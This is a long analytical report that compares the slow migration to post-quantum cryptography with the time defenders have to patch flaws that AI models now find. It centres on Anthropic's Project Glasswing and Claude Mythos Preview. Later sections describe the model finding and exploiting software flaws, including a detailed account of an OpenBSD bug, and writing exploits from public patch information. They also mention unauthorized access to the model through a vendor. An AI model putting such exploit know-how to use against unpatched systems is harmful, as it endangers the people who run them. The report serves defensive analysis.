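SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Certificate authorities sign the fingerprint rather than the certificate itself. If an attacker can make a harmless certificate and a malicious one with the same fingerprint (a collision), they can ask an authority to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the malicious one. SHA-1's replacement, SHA-2, was ready before anyone had found a serious weakness in SHA-1.

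| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | NIST publishes the SHA-2 standard |
| February 2005 | Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announce a faster way to find SHA-1 collisions |
| March 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010 |
| January 2011 | NIST allows it until the end of 2013 |
| September 2014 | Google announces that Chrome will phase out SHA-1 certificates |
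| January 2016 | Public certificate authorities stop issuing them |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox begin rejecting them |
| February 2017 | Google and a Dutch research institute produce the first actual collision |
| December 2022 | NIST sets the end of 2030 for the last remaining uses |

The web took a little over 14 years from the new standard to the rejection of the old certificates, which is in the middle of NIST's range of 10 to 20 years. Quartz gives 12 years, which matches the time from the 2005 attack to the browsers' cutoff. Migrating every system will take 28 years, and only if everyone meets the 2030 date. NIST's range is therefore reasonable for the main part of a migration but too short for the whole migration.

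Progress was also uneven. SHA-1 certificates stayed in common use for nine years after the attack, despite warnings and a federal deadline, which NIST extended. The web finished replacing them 28 months after Google set a date for Chrome to start warning users.

Some owners still could not upgrade in time. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay asked for new SHA-1 certificates after the cutoff because thousands of its card terminals could not verify SHA-2 signatures. Mozilla agreed to an exception because shops would otherwise have been unable to take cards.

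Quartz considers SHA-1 the simpler of the two transitions, and the sizes involved support that. A SHA-2 fingerprint is 12 bytes longer than a SHA-1 fingerprint, and the signatures stayed the same size. Companies that replace signatures today have to deal with thousands of extra bytes, new keys and new hardware. But they have better tools. Many websites now renew their certificates automatically every few weeks or months, whereas in 2014 people commonly installed them by hand and forgot about them for years.

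### What separates fast links from slow ones

An upgrade can be slow even when the old and new systems can run side by side. IPv6, the newer internet address system, has run alongside the old one since the 1990s, and in the third quarter of 2026 it carried 30% of the requests in TechnologyChecker's data, slightly less than a year earlier. TLS 1.3 dates from 2018 and is already nearly universal in the same data. A site that turned on TLS 1.3 got faster and safer connections the same day. An internet provider that adopts IPv6 has to keep the old addresses working, so it does extra work for little gain until nearly everyone else has moved.

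| Upgrade | Who has to act | What the first to move gains | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange on the web | A few browser makers and large server operators | Protection at once | 2% to 73% in under three years |
| SHA-1 certificates after 2014 | Browser makers, then every site | Avoids warnings to visitors | 28 months |
| Post-quantum web certificates | Authorities, four approval programs, then every site | Little until browsers refuse old ones | First ones due in 2027 |
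| IPv6 | Thousands of network operators | Little | 30% after some three decades |
| Embedded devices | Each maker and each owner | Little until the old keys go | Mostly not started |

An upgrade spreads quickly when a few organizations can make it for everyone, when it reaches machines without their owners having to decide anything, and when early adopters don't have to wait for the rest. Overhead also matters, though perhaps less than people expect. Hybrid key exchange made every handshake noticeably larger, but it still spread quickly because the people who chose to accept that overhead controlled the software.

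When organizations gain little by upgrading first, someone has to be able to set a deadline. Browser makers can do this for public websites, so post-quantum certificates could spread much faster after 2027 than their slow start suggests. Cloudflare (2026) now plans to be fully post-quantum in 2027 instead of 2029, a reasonable promise because it owns most of what it has to change. Hospital scanners have no equivalent of a browser maker to set a deadline. A hospital's technicians can refuse old signatures only by disconnecting the machines that still use them, so a hospital that needs its scanner will keep accepting the old signatures.

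## How a moving threat date changed the deadlines

Browser makers don't set deadlines for equipment such as hospital scanners, so governments have been setting dates instead. For several years the American target was 2035. In June 2026 the White House moved the deadline for the most important civilian systems up to 2030, and by December NIST was preparing to tighten its own timetable again. Researchers had meanwhile worked out how to break the same keys with a much smaller quantum computer, though nobody was known to have built a CRQC.

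### The shrinking machine

Physical qubits, the ones engineers build, make errors too often to run Shor's algorithm directly. Even at one error per thousand operations, a calculation with billions of steps would fail almost immediately. Engineers therefore spread each error-corrected, or logical, qubit across many physical ones and repeatedly check them against one another. The usual scheme, the surface code, takes more than a thousand physical qubits for each logical one.

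A 2012 estimate put the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048) at about a billion. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå cut this to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (2021). They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors, an error rate of 0.1%, a round of error checks every microsecond, and control electronics that react within 10 microseconds. Their method needed about 6,200 logical qubits.

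Gidney kept all four assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). Most of the saving in qubits came from the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm raises a number to an enormous power and keeps the remainder after dividing by the RSA key, and older circuits stored intermediate results that were as long as the key. Gidney adapted a 2024 method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that computes the answer modulo one small prime at a time and adds each piece to a running total, keeping only the total's leading digits. Each piece reuses the same small workspace, so about 1,400 logical qubits are enough. Gidney also packed idle logical qubits more densely and found savings in preparing the special states that the hardest operations use up.

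The smaller machine takes up to a week instead of 8 hours. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. The 2025 figures of a million qubits and a week are both upper limits, so the real total is somewhat lower, but the attacker mostly makes up for having fewer qubits by running them for longer.

Three papers in early 2026 went further. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster and colleagues at the startup Iceberg Quantum estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits at the same speed and error rate. They used denser error-correcting codes, which need links between qubits that are not neighbors. Such links are hard to build on a chip.

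*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, estimates that breaking elliptic-curve keys would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the hardest operations, compared with about 6.5 billion for Gidney's RSA attack. The keys are only 256 bits long, so the calculation uses much shorter numbers than an attack on RSA. On a flat grid with a 0.1% error rate, the attack would need under 500,000 physical qubits and take minutes. Google kept the circuits secret and published a cryptographic proof that it has them.

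Cain and colleagues, from Caltech and the startup Oratomic, assumed different hardware in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Their qubits are single atoms that lasers can move, so any two can interact and the denser codes become practical. Each step takes far longer than on a chip. With 26,000 atoms, breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take a few days, and breaking RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long.

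| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | Flat grid, links to neighbors only |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Same speed and errors, longer links |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Flat grid, links to neighbors only |
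| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 10,000 to 26,000 | Movable atoms, slow steps |

The elliptic-curve figures matter most for recorded web traffic because most sessions use elliptic-curve keys. At twenty minutes a key, one machine would break about 26,000 keys a year, a tiny share of any large archive.

All of these machines are far beyond existing hardware. A week-long run requires about 600 billion rounds of error checks without a fatal mistake. The Chinese company Origin Quantum's newest processor, launched in May 2026, has 180 qubits. Caltech physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, but holding atoms still is much easier than computing with them. However, the estimates fell because of better mathematics, so the time until the threat arrives, $z$, can shorten considerably in a month when no laboratory has built anything.

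### What the experts expect

None of these papers gives a date. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani survey experts on the question each year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. In the 2025 edition, 26 experts put the chance of a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 in 24 hours at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Respondents chose bands of likelihood instead of exact numbers, so the ends of each range are low and high readings of the same answers. A year earlier the 10-year range was 19–34%, though part of the rise may come from changes in who answered.

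These odds could be too high, because people who work on quantum computers have reasons to be optimistic about them, and Mosca co-founded a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. They could also be too low, because the experts answered before the 2026 papers, and the 24-hour condition excludes Gidney's machine, which would still be very useful to a spy agency.

Taken at face value, the survey suggests that 2035 is late. For a system that finishes migrating at the end of that year, there is roughly a one in three to one in two chance that a quantum computer able to break its old cryptography will arrive first. On the curves Shaw fitted to the same survey, finishing in 2030 cuts that chance to between 8% and 22%.

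### How the dates moved

President Biden set the 2035 goal in a May 2022 memorandum, 28 years after Shor first presented his algorithm. In a 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues at NIST proposed discouraging the weaker key sizes of RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and banning all key sizes after 2035.

American policy then loosened for a while. A June 2025 order dropped a rule that would have required agencies to start buying post-quantum products within 90 days of CISA listing the types available, according to *Post-Quantum Deadlines Are Likely About to Compress. Here's What I'm Seeing* (2026), an article by a consultant who sells migration services.

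Executive Order 14412 (numbered 14409 in early press reports) set deadlines again in June 2026. It gave agencies until 31 December 2030 to move key establishment to PQC and until 31 December 2031 to move signatures. The deadlines apply to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", meaning those whose failure or exposure would do severe damage.

Two days later, the budget director told agencies how to comply in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The objective is to mitigate "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, five years earlier than the date in Biden's memorandum, which used nearly the same wording. Agencies are to take inventory in 2026 and 2027, run pilots until 2028, and do most of the important work between 2028 and 2030. They must give priority to systems holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030. The remaining systems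 have until 2035, depending on risk and on what vendors sell. Otto describes the order as moving the deadline for the whole transition to 2030, but it does so only for key establishment on the priority systems.

NIST published the final version of its transition report, IR 8547, on 27 October. Ivezic reports that it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods of every approved size after 2030, whereas the draft deprecated only the weaker sizes. It still disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Agencies may keep using a deprecated algorithm at their own risk, but may not use a disallowed one in federal systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST's warning that the 2030 and 2031 dates "leave little margin". The 2030 date comes a little over six years after the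 standards, while past migrations took 10 to 20 years.

This timetable lasted 37 days. On 3 December, after the AI companies' discoveries, NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency will soon issue an earlier schedule for retiring the old algorithms.

Classified and military networks follow separate rules. In October the NSA (2026) announced that from 2027 new commercial products for these systems must be able to run quantum-resistant algorithms, and that by 2030 agencies must retire older equipment that cannot run them.

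| Who | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, priority systems | End of 2030 and 2031 | Key establishment, then signatures |
| US civilian agencies, other systems | 2035 | Complete the migration |
| US national security systems | 2027 and 2030 | New purchases support PQC, then old equipment goes |
| United Kingdom | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Plan, then priority systems, then everything |
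| European Union | End of 2026, 2030 and 2035 | Start, then high-risk uses, then most others |
| Australian government | End of 2030 | Stop using the old public-key methods |
| Google | 2029 | Complete its own migration |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Complete their own migrations |

Several companies have moved faster than any law requires. Google set its 2029 date in March 2026, three months before the order. Microsoft's target was 2033 according to the consultant's account from May, and 2029 according to Coker's from October. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but moved their targets to the first half of 2027 after their own models found weaknesses in existing cryptography.

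Britain kept its deadlines. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

### Why key establishment goes first

The order and Vought's phases both put key establishment before signatures. This fits the threat, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now but can't forge signatures until a CRQC exists. An agency that can't afford to migrate both at once therefore prevents more harm by changing its key exchange first.

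Signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, are an exception because some devices will never accept a new verification key. Buyers need to address this before purchase, and the NSA (2026) now tells them to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures.

The rule also assumes that forgery needs a machine nobody has. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken", which to cryptographers means any attack faster than the design allows. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this. If someone found a practical attack on P-256 that runs on ordinary computers, they could forge signatures immediately, and the reason for leaving signatures until later would no longer hold.

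### Why the warning produced so little

Suppose a hospital could protect its patients' records for $1 million. If it does nothing, there is a 60% chance that a foreign power will read the records in 15 years and do $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $6 million, or about $2.2 million in today's money at a 7% discount rate, so the work is worth paying for. But most of the harm would fall on patients. If the hospital would bear a tenth of it, in lawsuits and lost reputation, its expected loss is only about $220,000, and its managers will sensibly spend the million on something else.

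In practice the hospital might bear even less. A passive tap leaves no trace, so patients would have trouble proving where a leak came from, and the managers who made the decision would probably have retired by then.

Suppliers have a related problem. A maker of hardware security modules has little reason to develop a post-quantum model until customers ask for one, and customers can't budget for one until it is on sale. Even a determined buyer has to wait for its slowest supplier. According to the same consultant, an assessment of more than 1,350 European organizations by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that most were largely unprepared and that many operators in critical sectors had no plans to invest.

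A lack of money and staff also limits what smaller operators can do. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organizations with few resources will have the greatest difficulty. Keyfactor sells certificate management tools, so Hickman has a commercial interest in this claim, but the problem is plausible for a rural water company with two technicians.

Much of the delay before 2024 was reasonable. There was no final standard to implement until August 2024, and a hospital that had rushed to adopt SIKE would have been worse off than one that did nothing. But that doesn't explain why 41% of the professionals ISACA polled in 2025 said their organizations had no plans.

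A deadline can change the managers' calculation even if nothing about the quantum computer changes. If the hospital will lose a government contract in 2031 unless it migrates, the managers face a large, near-term loss to the hospital itself.

### Y2K

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in the 1970s. Most organizations did little until the second half of the 1990s, when they repaired the great majority of important systems within about four years. The work cost the United States around $100 billion.

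Knowing the exact date of the Y2K problem let everyone plan backward from it, and nobody could argue for an extension, but it did not make people start early. U.S. officials set a March 1999 goal for the federal government's critical systems, nine months before the deadline, and agencies had about 92% of them ready by then. Congress had provided $3.35 billion in emergency money the previous autumn, and agencies reported their progress to the budget office every quarter.

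Y2K differed from the quantum problem in who would suffer and how soon they would know. A bank that hadn't fixed its software would have shown its own customers wrong balances in January 2000. Engineers could also test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. The hospital can test whether its new key exchange works, but it can't find out whether anyone recorded its old sessions, and it may never learn that someone has read them.

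Because so little went wrong in 2000, some people concluded that the Y2K repairs had been a waste. They point out that Italy and South Korea spent much less and also had few failures. Others reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made. The migration to PQC may well end in the same argument, because there would be few visible failures whether the migration had worked or the threat had been overstated.

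Soghoian draws a different lesson from Y2K and worries about a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that made 2000 uneventful. The worry is reasonable, because a hurried change to a hospital's certificates could disconnect its scanners and harm patients sooner than a quantum computer would. But most of the Y2K planning happened after organizations stopped putting it off, and American agencies still have four years until their first deadline.

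### What the deadlines can enforce

Few of the new deadlines are enforceable. The American order binds federal agencies, but it creates no right that anyone outside the government can enforce and sets no penalty for an agency that misses a date. It affects private companies mainly through federal contracts. The order gave officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to comply by the end of 2030, and that rule must go through public comment before it binds anyone.

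The British and G7 dates are advice, and the EU's roadmap is voluntary. The European Commission has proposed amending a cybersecurity directive to require member states to have a policy on the transition, but not to complete it. Canada's Treasury Board has required post-quantum clauses in new federal technology contracts since April 2026. Six weeks after that rule took effect, there was still no public information on which departments had followed it.

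The strongest American rule covers purchases for national security systems. From 1 January 2027, companies can sell new products for those systems only if the products can run the approved algorithms. Because the rule applies directly to suppliers from a known date, it also addresses the problem of buyers and sellers waiting for each other. But a product that supports PQC can still run with it switched off, and exclusive use of PQC isn't required until 2030 for network equipment and 2033 for operating systems.

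The deadlines come without guaranteed funding. A 2024 White House estimate put the cost of migrating civilian federal systems at $7.1 billion over the decade to 2035. The June order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and Vought told agencies to fit the work into cloud moves and hardware replacements they had already planned. This is a sensible way to save money, but agencies set those replacement schedules for other reasons, and equipment due for replacement in 2033 will miss the 2030 deadline unless someone pays to replace it early.

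The order's first test was whether agencies would file their migration plans by 22 October 2026. Agencies email the plans to the budget office, and as of early December no public count of how many arrived seems to exist. Y2K officials published figures for each agency, which let Congress and reporters embarrass the agencies that were behind, but outsiders can't do the same here because they haven't seen the plans.

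The deadlines that officials have visibly met so far were for writing documents. The budget office had 90 days to issue its guidance and issued it in two days. There is little evidence yet about whether the dates will speed up the replacement of equipment in thousands of offices. The companies that moved their targets earlier were reacting at least partly to the same research as the governments, so the earlier targets aren't good evidence that the order worked. Anthropic and OpenAI chose 2027 without any law requiring it, and their promise covers only their own systems.

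A deadline also can't shorten every step. The consultant estimates that official validation of a cryptographic module takes 18 months or longer, so a supplier that submitted one in December 2026 could expect a certificate around the middle of 2028, at least a year and a half after the purchasing rule takes effect. The June order told NIST to speed up validation and gave it 180 days to revise the process.

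## What the migration suggests about the speed of hardening against AI

Mosca's test for live attacks also applies to a hardening window in AI if its terms are redefined. Migration time, $y$, is now the time defenders need to find the flaws in their software, write fixes, ship them and install them everywhere. Threat arrival, $z$, is the time until attackers have a comparable AI model. If $y > z$, attackers get that model while some of the flaws are still open. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, provides some evidence on both quantities.

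### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

The partners Anthropic named on 7 April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. It then widened access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 other organizations | Claude Mythos Preview |
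| 2 June | About 150 more organizations | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 21 August | Users of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code | Its successor, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers | Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on hacking tasks |
| 8 October | Open-source projects that apply | Reports from a scanner that uses Mythos and other Claude models |

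The groups added in June worked in power, healthcare, communications and other industries, and brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the August step, which came with a $35 million fund for open-source security.

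Most of the early members write widely used software, so one repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect a very large number of machines. But a repair protects a machine only after its owner installs it, and few of those owners were in the program. *Mythos-Class Frontier Models as System-Level Disruptors in Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Campbell, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cyber defense agency, had no access as of late April.

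### What the model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post published with the April announcement, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should forbid, such as taking control of the machine.

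One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A computer that sends data over the internet keeps a list of gaps in the data that the receiver has acknowledged. OpenBSD checked that the end of each acknowledged stretch was valid, but not the start. Positions in the data are 32-bit numbers that wrap around, so an attacker could choose a start about two billion positions away, which OpenBSD would treat as both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far. The system then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one and crashed. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost under $20,000 in total.

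The bigger change was in writing exploits. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed, Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, though the test left out some of the browser's defenses. Anthropic engineers with no security training left the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

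### From finding a flaw to fixing it

At the time of the April announcement, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and many open-source maintainers had not yet heard about them. Anthropic was having outside experts check each of the most serious findings before reporting it, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms.

The table shows progress since then on open-source software, the only part that outsiders can follow. The May figures for reports and patches cover only flaws rated high or critical.

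| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 421 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic (2026) had reported flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 12% of them. Over 98% of everything the models had found, which was the measure used in April, was still unpatched, although some of those findings will turn out not to be real.

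Some of the harshest verdicts on patching come from counting flaws that maintainers hadn't been told about. In June the security blog flyingpenguin (2026) compared the 75 patches with all 23,019 findings. Of the 530 serious flaws maintainers knew of, they had patched 14% within weeks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also noted that almost none had been patched, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic said the number was low because its standard 90-day disclosure period had barely started, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system.

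In November the security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes than Anthropic did. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German news site KIberblick, traced the gap to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries the ledger marks as "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

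The larger count also rose faster, from 421 to 629 in about two months, or roughly 100 patches a month. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 flaws Anthropic has reported. The pace may increase, since about half of the reports were less than two months old. But the models added nearly 12,000 new findings in the same two months.

### Why people are the slow part

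Fixing a flaw involves several groups, and finding it is now the fastest step. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through this review process and said it lacked the capacity to send the rest. It sent another 3,225 directly, without the same review, leaving the maintainers to check them.

How much work that is depends on the quality of the reports. The 94% confirmation rate covers only the 17% of findings that outsiders reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer decides not to fix. In September, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical. The maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Yet in April, expert contractors had agreed exactly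 with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may mark down a flaw that looks alarming in isolation. They may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own work.

Two projects received reports of very different quality. In the spring, the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data transfer tool, received five supposedly confirmed findings, of which one was a low-severity vulnerability. Of 34 later reports that they published, they rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck. The code analysis tool radare2 is maintained by one person as a hobby. The maintainer, who writes as pancake (2026), reports in *Myths in R2Land* that he received 372 reports in one email at 1 a.m. and found no false positives. The project's policy was to fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

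Firefox had more developers to work on fixes. Its April release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which took over 100 developers about two months, according to pancake. That is fewer than three fixes per developer in one of the best-staffed open-source projects.

Companies that fix their own code don't have to persuade volunteers to act, and they seem to move faster. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, another of its models, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The figures for open-source software probably understate Glasswing's total effect, because they leave out whatever Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners fixed in their own products without announcing it.

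Patches, once written, may also not reach the systems that need them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from a version people run. Anthropic warns that the 629 patches may not have been widely installed, and its dashboard doesn't count installations.

### How long the lead lasted

The lead depends on the skill, because an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the public evidence on both skills.

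Mythos Preview had a real lead in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Claims that the two models were equal mostly relied on results for an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests too easy to separate them. Harder tests did separate them. In one, Cheng and colleagues gave models 41 old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any with the same setup.

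Mythos's lead over other models in finding flaws may have been very small. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also funded far more searching, so the jump doesn't prove that Mythos was better at finding them. Epoch AI cites a startup's claim that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, while Epoch AI thought its main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

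Duplicate reports are further evidence of this. The ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and over 1,600 by November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Some of the duplicates may be the model's own repeats, or the result of a late update to the ledger. But where other researchers did find a flaw first, attackers could have found it too.

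Seven months ahead of trend means that the best models were expected to reach this level in about November 2026, with a full range of July 2026 to May 2027. That is close to the 6 to 12 months that Cheng and colleagues forecast in May. Both estimates are for the best models, which most companies keep on their own servers, where they can block hacking requests and ban users.

Models with downloadable weights are the bigger worry, because nobody can supervise or recall a copy. Campbell cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months on average, and by 5 to 22 months on some benchmarks. Adding the average to Epoch AI's seven months gives ten months, or February 2027. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, seven months after Glasswing began. Epoch AI's comparison dates from June, so it can't show whether Kimi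 writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Kimi's release could have ended the lead in November at the earliest, and may not have ended it at all.

The lead in writing exploits therefore probably lasted between six months and a year, while there may have been almost no lead in finding flaws. A theft of the model's weights would have ended both leads at once. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions that by the end of April there were reports of unauthorized access to the model through an outside vendor.

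### How much of the world a window protects

A short calculation shows why the time to install a fix matters so much. The numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a window lasts $W$ months, and a fix for some flaw ships after a delay of $d$ months. Then owners start installing it, and every $h$ months half of the machines that are still exposed get the update. When the window closes, $W - d$ months have passed since the fix came out, which is enough time for $(W-d)/h$ halvings. The protected share is

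$$1 - 2^{-(W-d)/h}.$$

If the fix ships after the window closes, the share is zero.

With a seven-month window and a one-month delay, six months remain. A browser that updates itself might have an $h$ of half a month, so six months allow twelve halvings and leave one machine in 4,096 exposed. An embedded device, such as a hospital scanner or a factory controller, might have an $h$ of 60 months, so six months is a tenth of a halving and leaves 93% of the devices exposed.

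The migration to PQC gives an $h$ between these. By Cloudflare's figures, the share of connections without post-quantum key exchange fell from 98% to 27% in 34 months. That is a little under two halvings, so $h$ was about 18 months.

| Type of system | $h$ | Protected after 7 months | Protected after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-like | Half a month | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| At the pace of post-quantum key exchange | 18 months | 21% | 39% |
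| Embedded-device-like | 60 months | 7% | 14% |

Doubling the window makes almost no difference to the browser and still leaves most of the devices exposed. Even if the fix ships sooner, after four and a half months, the longest Anthropic allows between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, a seven-month window protects 97% of browsers but only 3% of devices. To protect 90% of the devices, the window would have to stay open for more than 16 years after the fix came out.

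The formula understates the risk in some ways. It assumes that every machine updates eventually, but a device whose maker has gone out of business never will. It also treats each machine separately, while an attacker may need only one unprotected machine to get into a network. If each of a network's 100 machines independently has a 97% chance of being protected, the chance that all of them are protected is only about 5%.

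The row based on key exchange may be too harsh. Several browser makers adopted that upgrade at different times over more than a year, so the 18 months reflect when they chose to adopt it as well as how fast it was installed. An urgent security fix for a single browser should spread much faster.

The value of $h$ will matter even more after the window closes, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public reference number of a known flaw and the identifier of the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit unaided. The two examples they describe in most detail each took under a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled person used to need days or weeks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can work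 from public clues about a flaw, so keeping the details secret until a release is ready protects users less than it did. Once attackers have such a model, users will need to install each fix before attackers can use it to build an exploit.

### Does the speed of the migration carry over?

Carlini and colleagues made the comparison with cryptography at the end of their April post. They pointed out that NIST launched a competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, in 2006, although its predecessor SHA-2 was unbroken and still is. NIST started its post-quantum work in 2016, when quantum computers were probably more than a decade away. They called for a similar early effort against AI-driven attacks and added that "this time, the threat is not hypothetical."

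NIST started work early on both SHA-3 and the post-quantum standards, but SHA-3 took nine years and the post-quantum standards took slightly less. Neither delay left anyone open to an attack that was already possible. Flaws that an AI model can exploit today have to be fixed faster.

The pessimistic reading of the migration is that if three decades of warning and an agreed fix left most systems unconverted, seven to fourteen months will not be enough to harden systems against AI. In Glasswing's first seven months, 12% of the reported open-source flaws were patched, which gives no reason to expect otherwise.

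Some of the delays in the migration don't apply to patches, though, and the comparison is only as good as the ones that do.

| What slowed the move to PQC | Does it slow patching too? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew when the threat would arrive | Much less, because the model already exists |
| NIST needed nearly eight years to choose and write standards | No, each maintainer can write a fix |
| Both ends of a connection had to change | Rarely |
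| Official validation takes a year or more | Yes, for certified equipment |
| Each owner has to install the change | Yes, unless updates are automatic |
| Some hardware can't be changed | Yes |

The optimistic reading rests mainly on the first three rows. A patch is usually much smaller than a change of algorithm. OpenBSD could have blocked the attack described above by checking one more number, which adds nothing to the size of any message and requires no change to the computer at the other end. A patch also protects people as soon as they install it, like post-quantum key exchange and unlike post-quantum certificates. Browsers and phones can already install patches without asking their owners.

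AI can do part of the work too. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the October scanner sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. Models can also sort reports, remove duplicates and write the steps that reproduce a flaw. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because developers will use such models to catch flaws before they ship code. They compare this with fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing did help attackers, as people first feared, but it is now a standard defensive tool.

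These advantages matter most where hardening was already fast. A proposed fix still needs a maintainer who understands the code and trusts the change, and curl's experience suggests that people who get many poor reports start to ration their attention. Since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, so an attacker can read them at the same time as the maintainers. AI also does little for the last three rows of the table. A model can write new software for a scanner in an afternoon, but the hospital must still wait for the manufacturer to approve it and for a technician to install it.

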